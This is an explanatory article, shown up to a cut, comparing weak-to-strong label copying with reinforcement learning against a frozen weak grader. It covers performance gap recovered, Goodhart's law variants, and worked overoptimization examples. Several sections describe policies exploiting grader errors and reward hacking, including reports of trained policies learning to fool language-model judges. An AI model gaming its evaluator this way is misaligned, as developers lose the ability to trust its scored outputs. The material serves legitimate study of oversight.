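# Copying a Weak Supervisor's Labels and Optimizing Against a Weak Grader: How the Two Fail and What Each Shows About the Other

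## Two ways a weak model can supervise a stronger one

Weak-to-strong supervision is the training of a capable AI model on the judgments of a less capable judge. It matters because developers train language models partly on human ratings, and a rating is only as good as the rater's ability to check the work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. To study the problem on existing models, the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. They trained the larger model only on the small model's labels, then measured its performance against the correct answers.

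The small model can pass that opinion on in two different ways. It can label a fixed set of examples, and the larger model learns to copy the labels. Or it can score the larger model's own work while training pushes the scores up. Both methods can be used for marking maths answers.

### Copying fixed labels

Suppose a developer has ten thousand written solutions to competition problems and no answer key. A small model reads each solution once and marks it right or wrong, making a fair number of mistakes. The developer then trains a larger model to predict these marks from the problems and solutions. The larger model outputs a probability that each solution was marked "right", and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to move this probability towards the small model's mark. Training ends after one or two passes through the data.

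The small model here is the *weak supervisor* and the larger one is the *strong student*. The supervisor's marks are *fixed labels* because it gave them once, on solutions chosen beforehand, and the student's training cannot change them.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues built almost exactly this setup at Anthropic in 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their supervisor had half a billion parameters and their student four billion. The three yes-or-no tasks were marking maths, judging chat replies and checking programs. To make a supervisor modestly competent, researchers usually train the small model on correct labels for one part of the data, then have it label a separate part for the student.

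The student can become a better marker than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues reason that a large model has already picked up a good sense of what a correct solution looks like from its initial training, so the labels only have to point it to the task. A student that learns to judge whether a solution is correct will correctly mark some of the solutions that the supervisor got wrong, while one that learns to predict what the supervisor would say will copy the supervisor's mistakes too. Burns and colleagues call the better outcome *weak-to-strong generalization*, and they found at least some of it in most cases.

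### Training against a grader

The second arrangement starts with only the problems. The larger model writes a solution to each, and the small model scores it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, then adjusts the larger model's weights to make high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats many times with new solutions. The larger model is called the *policy* and the small model the *grader*. A grader is *frozen* if its weights stay the same throughout.

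Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this loop at Google DeepMind with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as the policy and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen grader. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The grader read each problem and the policy's visible solution, but not its private reasoning, and gave eight independent verdicts. The policy's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. The grader could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

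The researchers had the right answers, but in the main runs they used them only to track how the rewards affected the policy's real accuracy. That accuracy is an instance of *true quality*, meaning whatever the developer actually wants from the outputs. Where no answer key exists, experimenters often use a much larger model's judgments as a stand-in for true quality and keep them out of training.

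### Who picks the cases

The two setups differ in who chooses the cases that the weak model judges. With fixed labels, the developer chooses them before training starts, whereas a grader scores whatever the policy produces, and the policy's outputs change in response to the scores. The setups also seem to differ in that one teaches the larger model to judge and the other teaches it to write, but this difference is incidental, because fixed labels can also teach a model to produce things. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, the weak labels were moves, which the student learned to play.

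Suppose the small model passes any solution that justifies its hardest step only with the words "by a well-known theorem". If the developer has it label a fixed set of ten thousand solutions, perhaps thirty of them do this. The student gets some wrong labels from them, but the number of wrong labels doesn't grow during training. If the same small model instead grades a policy's solutions during training, the policy will sooner or later write the phrase by chance in a bad solution and earn full marks. Training then makes the phrase slightly more common in the next batch, where it earns full marks again. The grader's error rate rises even though the grader hasn't changed, because the policy writes more of the solutions that it misjudges.

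*Exploitation* means gaining score from outputs that the grader wrongly credits. If it goes far enough, the policy reaches *overoptimization*, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers disagree about whether this feedback makes the second setup different in kind from the first or only in degree.

Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a policy with *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same pieces of text. It is zero when the trained policy writes just as the starting policy did, and it grows as the trained policy comes to favour text that the starting policy would hardly ever have written. Researchers also use it to measure *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly training or selection pushes outputs towards high scores. Many training methods subtract a penalty proportional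 to the KL divergence from the reward, so that the policy moves away from the starting policy only where the gain in score outweighs the penalty.

### Measuring how much a student recovers

The standard measure for fixed labels is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced and Wen and colleagues still used in 2026. It is calculated from the accuracies of the weak supervisor, the strong student, and a ceiling on the same test. The ceiling is the same large model as the student, trained on correct labels.

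$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor marks 60% of solutions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. Because PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, it is sensitive to noise when that gap is small. With a supervisor at 85% and a ceiling at 88%, a one-point error in the student's measured accuracy changes PGR by about 0.33.

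Work on graders uses the same phrase with a different meaning, so the figures are not comparable. Kenton and colleagues report that *debate*, in which the policy also acts as a critic and attacks each solution before the grader votes, recovered about 45% of the performance gap. But their floor is the policy's best accuracy after ordinary training against the same grader, 72.6%. Debate reached 74.7%, and a policy trained on the real answers reached 77.3%. If the floor were the grader's own accuracy of 66.7%, as Burns and colleagues would have it, debate would recover about three quarters of the gap, and ordinary training against the grader would recover more than half. The accuracies after training are also each run's peak, and finding that peak requires an answer key.

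### Four ways a proxy fails

A weak model's opinion is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning that proxies often become unreliable when they are used as targets. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) traces the law to the early 1970s, when several central banks began targeting monetary measures that had kept a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship broke down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can cause this kind of breakdown.

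*Regressional Goodhart* is the mildest and the hardest to escape. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team picked by height alone, whose players will be better than a random group but worse than their height suggested. If goal and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a candidate 20 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 10 points above on the goal, and one 40 points above on the proxy is 20 above on the goal. Stronger selection widens the gap between proxy and goal, but the goal still improves, so this sort of noise cannot by itself explain a run in which true quality goes down.

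In *extremal Goodhart*, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but stops doing so in the unusual ones that heavy selection reaches. For example, a wind gauge may read correctly in normal weather but too low in a storm beyond its design limits, when an accurate reading matters most.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when two things are correlated, but changing the one we act on does not change the one we want. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella will not make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version that could affect graders. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to credit length. A policy can then earn a higher score by writing longer answers that are no better.

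In *adversarial Goodhart*, someone games the measure. Thomas and Uminsky report that when England's health service set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances and put stretchers in hallways so they would count as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said they were when asked.

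This last kind, the adversarial one, differs from the other three in requiring an agent that knows what the proxy is and acts on that knowledge. The hospitals knew the target and worked back from it, whereas nobody was working against the gauge in the storm. The distinction matters for reinforcement learning because a policy can drift into a grader's blind spot without representing the grader at all, as in the well-known theorem example, where a phrase scored well and so became more frequent. Manheim and Garrabrant classify something close to this as adversarial: an incentive simply aligns an agent's efforts with the metric, and the damage then comes from extremal or regressional effects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton draw the line more sharply, at the point where the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". They judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for that, and warned that their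 results might stop holding once models became strong enough.

It is common but doubtful to equate copying fixed labels with regressional Goodhart and training against a grader with adversarial Goodhart. A small model's marking errors are not random noise, because they depend on the solution and cluster on the kinds of problem that are hard for it. And exploitation during training doesn't prove that the policy knew anything about its grader. Demski and Garrabrant do lend the shorthand some support, since they say the four kinds of Goodhart tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

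### Training from human feedback does both

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, uses the two setups in sequence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how well people would like an answer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to push the model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

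The second of those steps is the fixed-label setup with people as the supervisors. The third is the grader setup. It used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so only the reward model judged the policy's answers in that step. Developers can collect rankings of the new policy's answers and train a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, but most of their comparisons came from earlier policies trained only by imitation. A reward model therefore tends to have trained mostly on the kind of text the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. This is one reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the text on which the reward model trained, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

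The recipe is now only part of the process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it alongside a newer method that rewards answers a program can check, such as the final number in a maths problem. A learned proxy still scores the many qualities that no program can check.

The reward model is therefore a student while it learns from the comparisons and a grader once the policy starts to train against it. Burns and colleagues studied only the first stage. One of their three tasks was training reward models on a weak model's preferences, and they scored the results by how accurately they predicted human comparisons, leaving out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow. They hoped weak supervisors might one day produce superhuman reward models, which developers could then use to align superhuman systems. Suppose weak supervision does produce a reward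 model with a PGR of 0.9. The developer freezes it and trains a policy against it, and the policy soon writes answers unlike anything in the comparison data. Does the high PGR tell us how well the reward model will grade those answers?

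## The view that copying and searching fail in different ways

On one view, copying and searching fail in different ways, because copying a weak model's labels leaves its rare mistakes rare, while searching for answers it scores highly can make them common. If this is right, performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a student avoids its supervisor's errors on ordinary answers, and it is weak evidence about a policy that keeps changing what it writes to raise its score.

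Scott Garrabrant's 2018 essay *Optimization Amplifies* sets out the general idea. A random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 4 less than once in ten thousand tries, but the largest of a million such numbers exceeds 4 almost every time. A search therefore turns very small probabilities into large ones, and Garrabrant holds that "any optimization at all" has this effect, whether or not there is an adversary.

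In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind applied much the same idea to training. They hypothesised that "strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent" will find and exploit flaws in the reward, unless training includes something to prevent this, such as their debating critic. Every policy they trained directly against a language-model judge learned to fool it. Neither Garrabrant nor Kenton's team compared searching with copying fixed labels, so the contrast rests on theory about each method.

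### One grader used in two ways

Suppose a policy answers competition problems. Of its answers, 30% are correct, 69% are plainly wrong, and 1% are polished but wrong, with a fluent argument that hides an error. A weak grader passes 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones, and 95% of the polished wrong ones. It therefore misjudges 10.85% of all answers: 6.9 points are plainly wrong answers it passes, 3 points are correct answers it fails, and 0.95 points are polished wrong answers it passes.

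Suppose the grader first acts as a weak supervisor. It labels 10,000 of these answers, and a strong student learns to predict the labels. Assume that the student can recognise the three kinds of answer but cannot foresee which correct answers the grader will fail. The grader labels about 2,700 of the 3,000 correct answers "right" and about 300 "wrong". Because the student cannot tell these two groups apart, its best prediction is a 0.90 chance of a pass for every correct answer. In the same way, it learns 0.10 for the plainly wrong answers and 0.95 for the polished ones.

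If the developer counts any probability above one half as a pass, the student passes every correct answer, fails every plainly wrong one and passes every polished wrong one. It judges 99% of the answers correctly, compared with 89.15% for its supervisor. The ceiling is 100%, so PGR is 9.85 divided by 10.85, or 0.91.

The errors that the student could not predict averaged out over thousands of similar answers, but it copied the one it could predict. More labels would not help with that error. About 95 of the 100 polished answers are labelled "right", and if the supervisor labelled ten times as many, the student would only become surer that polished answers pass.

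Averaging also needs enough answers of the same kind. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give a case with three possible answers, where answer 1 is better than answers 2 and 3 but a noisy comparison favours it only 73% of the time. Suppose the data compare answers 1 and 2 a thousand times, but answers 1 and 3 only once. The reward model learns the first difference well, but the single comparison of answers 1 and 3 has a 27% chance of going the wrong way. If it does, standard training, run to completion, rates answer 3 above answer 1 by an unlimited margin. This mistake barely affects the model's accuracy on similar data, because answer 3 rarely appears there, but a policy trained hard against the same reward model gives answer 3 every time.

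Zhu and colleagues traced overoptimization to this kind of random variation in the labels, but accepted that consistent bias might also contribute. In the polished-answer example, the damage comes entirely from bias.

### A limit on what copying can do

A simple inequality caps the student's error. Whenever the student is wrong about an answer, either the supervisor is wrong about it too or the two of them disagree. Therefore

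$$P(\text{student wrong}) \;\le\; P(\text{supervisor wrong}) + P(\text{student and supervisor disagree}).$$

When a student copies faithfully, the last term is small, so the student's error rate cannot be much higher than its supervisor's. This limit can be very loose. In the example, the student disagrees with 9.95% of the grader's verdicts, which gives a limit of 20.8%, but the student's error rate is only 1%. The gap is large because the inequality counts every disagreement as a student error, and here the student is right in nearly all of them.

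Charikar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result in which disagreement counts in the student's favour. Write $w$ for the supervisor's label, $s$ for the student's prediction and $g$ for the truth, all as numbers, and measure error as the average squared difference. Then, under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[(w-g)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2].$$

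The student is more accurate than the supervisor if it is the best fit to the supervisor's labels among all the predictors it could have become, if mixing any two of these predictors gives another of them, and if one of them is exactly right. The possible students can be pictured as points on a flat sheet, with the supervisor as a point above it. Training picks the point on the sheet nearest to the supervisor. Since the truth is also on the sheet, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a right-angled triangle. The supervisor's error is the longest side, so it is larger than the student's error.

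With a flat sheet the inequality becomes an equality, which we can check on the example. The supervisor's squared error is 0.1085, and the squared disagreement between the student's probabilities (0.90, 0.10 and 0.95) and the grader's verdicts is 0.0896. The difference, 0.0189, is the student's squared error.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to the losses developers normally use for classification, with a small extra term. Charikar and colleagues also cover the case where no possible student is exactly right. This adds terms too, which shrink as the best possible student gets closer to the truth and the number of labels grows.

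The theorem guarantees no gain for a student flexible enough to reproduce all of its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, because such a student never disagrees with its supervisor. The gain comes from errors that the student cannot fit, and a very capable student may be able to fit most of them.

Both inequalities hold only for answers drawn from the same source as the labelled ones. This restriction matters little in a copying experiment, because researchers usually test on held-out examples from that source.

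### Choosing answers by a noisy score

Copying a label doesn't select anything. Selection starts when a developer uses the score to decide which answers to keep, and regressional Goodhart is the simplest account of what happens next. Let the proxy $M$ equal the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$ that is independent of the goal, with both following bell curves centred on zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula that in this case reduces to

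$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] \;=\; m\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}.$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, and with a goal variance of 4 and an error variance of 1 it is 0.8. In both cases, expected true value keeps rising with the score. Garrabrant concluded in his earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* that, if this is the only problem, one should still pick the option with the highest proxy score but expect its true value to be lower than that score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true quality fall in their experiments, so they concluded that either their reward models' errors broke the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart was at work. They thought extremal Goodhart mainly caused the fall.

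One way to break the assumptions is to make very large errors more common. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, kept the error independent of the goal and asked whether the proxy remains informative among the options that pass a strict cut. For bell-curve errors, which are light-tailed, and a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, their rough rule implies that the proxy stays informative until only the best one in 50 billion options is kept. For heavy-tailed power-law errors, they warn against keeping less than the top 14% at the same correlation, or less than the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9. If the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, the goal and the proxy can even become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

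Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked the same question about training with a KL penalty. They proved that if errors are independent and light-tailed, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score while staying close to the starting policy and doing no better than it. For example, suppose the reward model overrates an answer by 1,000 points and the starting policy writes that answer once in a million times. Training that makes it appear once in a thousand times adds about 1 point to the average score, even if the other answers don't improve, and the KL divergence is only about 0.006.

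The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed on the whole, including on text that a chat model had written. This is somewhat reassuring, but their favourable theorems also require errors to be independent of quality, and they think that probably isn't true in practice. A grader that gives only a pass or a fail can't have a heavy tail, because its reward stays between 0 and 1. So neither heavy tails nor independent noise could cause a collapse in the example.

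Errors that depend on quality can. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and kept the bell curves. If $c$ is the covariance between goal and error, the fraction in the formula becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+2c}.$$

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive, so harder selection still improves the goal. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers true quality by a quarter of a point. The error is large and negatively correlated with the goal, so the highest scores mostly go to poor answers that the proxy overrates, as with the polished wrong answers.

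Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed case in which large errors mostly occur where the goal is low. In that case, increasing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

### What changes when the policy writes the answers

Now let the weak model act as a frozen grader. Write $r(y)$ for the true quality of an answer $y$, $\hat r(y)$ for the grader's average score for it, and $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$ for the error. The policy $\pi$ has weights $\theta$, and reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that raises the average score fastest. That direction is the gradient, and it splits into two parts:

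$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)$ is the change in weights that makes answer $y$ more likely. Training pushes towards each answer in proportion to its score. The score is quality plus error, so part of the push is towards good answers and part is towards overrated ones. The training algorithm receives only the sum, so it can't separate them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the *proxy gap* as the policy's average score minus its average true quality. The error part of the gradient is the direction that widens this gap fastest.

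Errors in the scores affect selection only if they differ between answers. An error that is the same for every answer raises all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged, so, as Wahi points out, selecting by such a score works as well as selecting by true quality.

When a student copies a weak supervisor's labels, the gradient is an average over a fixed set of examples. The supervisor's errors therefore push the student towards wrong predictions, but not towards new cases where the supervisor makes more errors.

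The effect on the grader's error rate follows from what mathematicians call a *change of measure*, which rewrites an average over the new policy's answers as a weighted average over the starting policy's answers. With $\pi_0$ for the starting policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|e(y)|\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,|e(y)|\right].$$

The weight $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, called the *density ratio*, is how many times more often the new policy writes an answer than the starting policy did. For a pass-or-fail grader and answers that are either right or wrong, the average of $|e|$ is the grader's error rate. Before training, a developer can measure it only on the starting policy's answers, where it is 10.85%. If the ratio never exceeds some number $W$, the error rate during training can't exceed $W$ times 10.85%. The ratio for polished wrong answers can rise to 100,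 because they begin as 1% of the total. At that point the policy writes nothing else, and the grader is wrong 95% of the time.

A copying experiment that tests on the labelled distribution keeps the ratio at 1 throughout, whereas optimizing against a grader lets it vary. This is the strongest form of the claim that the two setups differ, because it ties the difference to a specific quantity.

A large density ratio permits large errors but doesn't guarantee them, because the policy may move towards answers that the grader judges accurately. In unfavourable cases, though, the errors do grow with the ratio. One example is *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so its density ratio is at most $n$. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), which studies a version of this method that protects private data, cites a result that the loss in true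 quality can grow with the square root of $n$ times the typical size of the reward model's error. Yet by the reward model's scores, best-of-n beats the starting policy $n$ times out of $n+1$.

### The same example under growing pressure

A standard formula describes where training against a grader would end up if it ran to completion with a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues state it for a policy that maximises its average score minus $1/L$ times its KL divergence from the starting policy:

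$$\pi_L(y) \;=\; \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{L\hat r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{L\hat r(y')}}.$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting share by the exponential of $L$ times its score, then divides by the sum in the denominator so that the shares add up to one. A larger $L$ means a weaker penalty and more optimization pressure. *GARDO* (2025) points out that, for a given $L$, the ratio between any two answers' shares depends only on their starting shares and the difference between their scores. In the example, the scores are the pass rates.

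| $L$ | Correct | Plainly wrong | Polished but wrong | Average score | Grader's error rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0.349 | 10.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.6% | 30.9% | 2.5% | 0.654 | 12.1% | 0.31 |
| 8.2 | 94.9% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.900 | 14.1% | 1.15 |
| 20 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.904 | 17.1% | 1.20 |
| 40 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 0.910 | 26.8% | 1.38 |
| 68 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.925 | 52.5% | 2.21 |
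| 100 | 16.8% | 0.0% | 83.2% | 0.942 | 80.7% | 3.58 |

Training against the grader works very well at first. Correct answers outscore plainly wrong ones by 0.80, so the ratio of correct to plainly wrong answers grows by a factor of $e^{0.8L}$, and by $L=8.2$ almost no plainly wrong answers are left. The policy has gone from 30% correct to 94.9%, far above the grader's own accuracy. Polished wrong answers outscore correct ones by only 0.05, so their ratio to correct answers grows more slowly, by a factor of $e^{0.05L}$. Once the plainly wrong answers are almost gone, further training mainly replaces correct answers with polished wrong ones. The two are equally common at about $L=68$, and by $L=100$ only 16.8% of the answers are correct.

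*Optimization Amplifies* gives a parallel example. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. If you draw enough numbers, the one you keep will almost certainly be near 1, because 1 is very slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. A difference too small to matter under weak selection can determine the result under strong selection.

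The grader's average score rises at every step in the table. From the accuracy peak to $L=100$, it rises about four points while accuracy falls 78. Even a developer who had a few true answers to compare with the scores might not be alarmed at the peak, where the average score is 0.900 and the true accuracy is 0.949. Nearly all the answers there are correct and the grader fails a tenth of the correct ones, so it looks slightly too strict.

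The student from the copying experiment has the same flaw because it learned the grader's pass rates, 0.95 for polished wrong answers and 0.90 for correct ones. If the developer froze the student and used its probabilities as the reward, the policy would match this table line by line, even though the student's PGR is 0.91.

The table also shows that KL divergence is a poor guide to damage. Accuracy rises 65 points between the start and the peak, over a divergence of 1.15, then falls 15 points over a further 0.23. Wahi makes the general point that a policy can move far in directions where its evaluator is accurate, or move only a little and reach a nearby exploit.

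An $L$ of 100 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.01, and many runs use no penalty at all. Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the weight to zero in most of their runs. Pressure also builds up over repeated rounds. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, analyzes training in which each round starts from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. The exponential factors multiply, so ten rounds at $L=10$ have the same effect as one at $L=100$, and the policy concentrates more and more on the answers with the highest scores.

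### What the collapse depends on

The formula describes the end point of training with a given penalty. Actual training moves there in small steps and may take a different route or stop early. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient methods, the usual family of algorithms for this kind of training, in a simplified setting with one question and exact gradients. They found that an answer's own contribution to its growth is proportional both to how often the policy already writes it and to how far its score exceeds the average. At the start of the example, correct answers have a share of 0.30 and beat the average score by 0.55, while polished wrong answers have a share of 0.01 and beat it by 0.60. If the kinds of answer shared no features, the push towards correct answers would at first be about 27 times as strong. A run of ordinary length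 might end with nearly all its answers correct and the polished wrong ones still rare.

This is a serious objection to reading the table as a forecast. Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores on sufficiently rare answers have a negligible effect on the policy for a given length of training. But their threshold for "sufficiently rare" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, and a share of 1% is well above it for all but very short runs. Neural networks also share features between answers. If most correct answers are polished too, rewarding them makes polish more common, which makes polished wrong answers somewhat more likely. Shang and colleagues include this spillover in their equations, but its size depends on the network.

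Their analysis also shows that most of the grader's errors in the example are harmless to the policy. The grader passes a tenth of the plainly wrong answers, which accounts for 6.9 of its 10.85 points of error, but this doesn't move the policy toward them because their score of 0.10 is below the starting average of 0.349. The damage depends on which of the other two scores is higher. If the grader passed 96% of correct answers instead of 90%, its error rate would fall by less than two points, to 9.05%, but there would be no collapse at any value of $L$ because correct answers would have the highest score.

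So the mathematics only partly supports the DeepMind hypothesis. If some wrong answers outscore every right one, and training can reach them and continues for long enough, true quality will fall. Whether every fixed grader has such answers is an empirical question. They seem likely to exist for a neural network that scores long free-text answers, because there are far more possible answers than anyone could check. They seem much less likely for a program that compares a final number with the right one. Wahi notes that an imperfect score can also produce steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

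### Collapse without an adversary

As with the well-known theorem phrase, the policy in this example needn't know that it has a grader. The three-type collapse is therefore a case of selection acting on errors, and "extremal Goodhart" describes it better than "adversarial Goodhart". *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that extremal Goodhart can happen without an adversary, though an adversary can exploit it. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization that developers should be able to avoid.

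In Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial model, an agent with its own goal sees that the regulator will select on a measure made up of the regulator's goal plus another factor. The agent makes that factor high in the cases that suit its own goal, so the regulator's selection serves the agent. The polished-answer example has no such agent. The error attached to each kind of answer is fixed, and the policy has no goal except the score. The formula also can't produce a kind of answer that the starting policy never wrote. A policy that understood its grader could, for instance, work out a new kind of wrong answer that passes 99% of the time.

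Accuracy falls in both situations, so the accuracy curve can't distinguish them. A better test is for the developer to tell the trained policy that a different grader, with different weaknesses, will now score its answers. If the policy's wrong answers shift to suit the new grader before it receives any new reward, selection on the old scores cannot explain the change.

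## The view that fixed-label results carry over through a better grader

On the second view, the weak model can label a fixed set of examples, a strong model can learn from those labels, and this strong student can then grade the policy in place of the weak model. If the student is a much better grader than the weak model, performance gap recovered (PGR) measures something that matters for reinforcement learning too.

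### From weak labels to a strong grader

Burns and colleagues proposed this use for their own results, for both reward models and safety classifiers (models that judge whether an output is dangerous). They wanted to draw out a strong model's judgments on questions such as whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true and whether code has a security hole. Ideally, such a judgment is robust enough for a developer to turn it into a reward and train against it. At the other extreme, it is fragile and people would only question the model by hand, as an "oracle", which puts little pressure on the model's errors because nothing trains against its answers.

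Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, described soon afterwards in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* how human raters could get help with the labels. People compare pairs of answers with an AI assistant's help, and the developer trains its most powerful model on these comparisons as a reward model, then uses it to train the agents. In another version, people judge debates between models, and the strong model learns to extend their judgments to new debates. Ansh Radhakrishnan, writing with researchers from Redwood Research, suggested that the rater ask the model to criticise both of its answers before giving a preference and a confidence, and that the reward model train only on the confident comparisons.

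Better labels leave a smaller gap for the student to cover. Leike's target was a model with up to 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level one. He guessed that plain training on weak labels might cover a factor of ten, and that people's ability to judge work they couldn't do themselves might cover another factor of ten to a hundred. Assistance for the raters would have to cover the rest.

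### What the plan assumes

The plan depends on the strong model already having the relevant concept, so that the labels only have to elicit it. There is good evidence that strong models sometimes do. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no supervisor. Their algorithm searches for labels that are mutually predictable, meaning the pretrained model can infer each one from the others, and that break no simple rule such as "two different answers cannot both be true". A 70-billion-parameter model trained on these labels judged the truth of common claims with 90.9% accuracy, against 92.0% for the same model trained on correct labels.

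They built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. As they expected, the algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. Weak labels could teach a model this preference, but a student that has to learn the concept from the labels has no independent way to tell which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues had a related worry, which was that their strong models' abilities may have been easier to elicit than superhuman ones would be, because the models had read a great deal of text in which people did similar tasks well.

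The labels must also elicit the general concept, not a version specific to the training dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong reward models on weak preference labels from one dataset and tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. In one case the student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 on another. They suspected that training on weak labels pulls the model's internal representations towards quirks of the source dataset, so they added a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. This often helped, and in one case the student's lead on an unfamiliar dataset rose from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But another student trained this way finished 0.33 points above its supervisor on familiar data and 2.61 points below it on unfamiliar data. A policy trained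 against a grader also produces unfamiliar data, and training pushes that data towards whatever the grader scores highly.

Finally, a grader as capable as the policy should recognise more of the wrong answers that the policy might find to exploit it. This is probably true on average, but if a few wrong answers within the policy's reach still outscore every right one, a stronger grader only delays the fall in accuracy.

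Experiments where a model grades itself give some indirect evidence. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a learned verifier marked answers against a checklist of the prompt's requirements, and training on its scores raised a small model's result on an instruction-following benchmark by up to 11.1 points. When the model served as its own verifier, the researchers had to keep training the verifier, replay old examples and add a term to stop it from collapsing. They also needed some correctly labelled data to anchor it. Equal capability was therefore not enough to make the grader trustworthy, though the results don't show that a frozen grader would have exploitable errors, because a frozen grader can't collapse in this way.

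### Graders trained on easy problems

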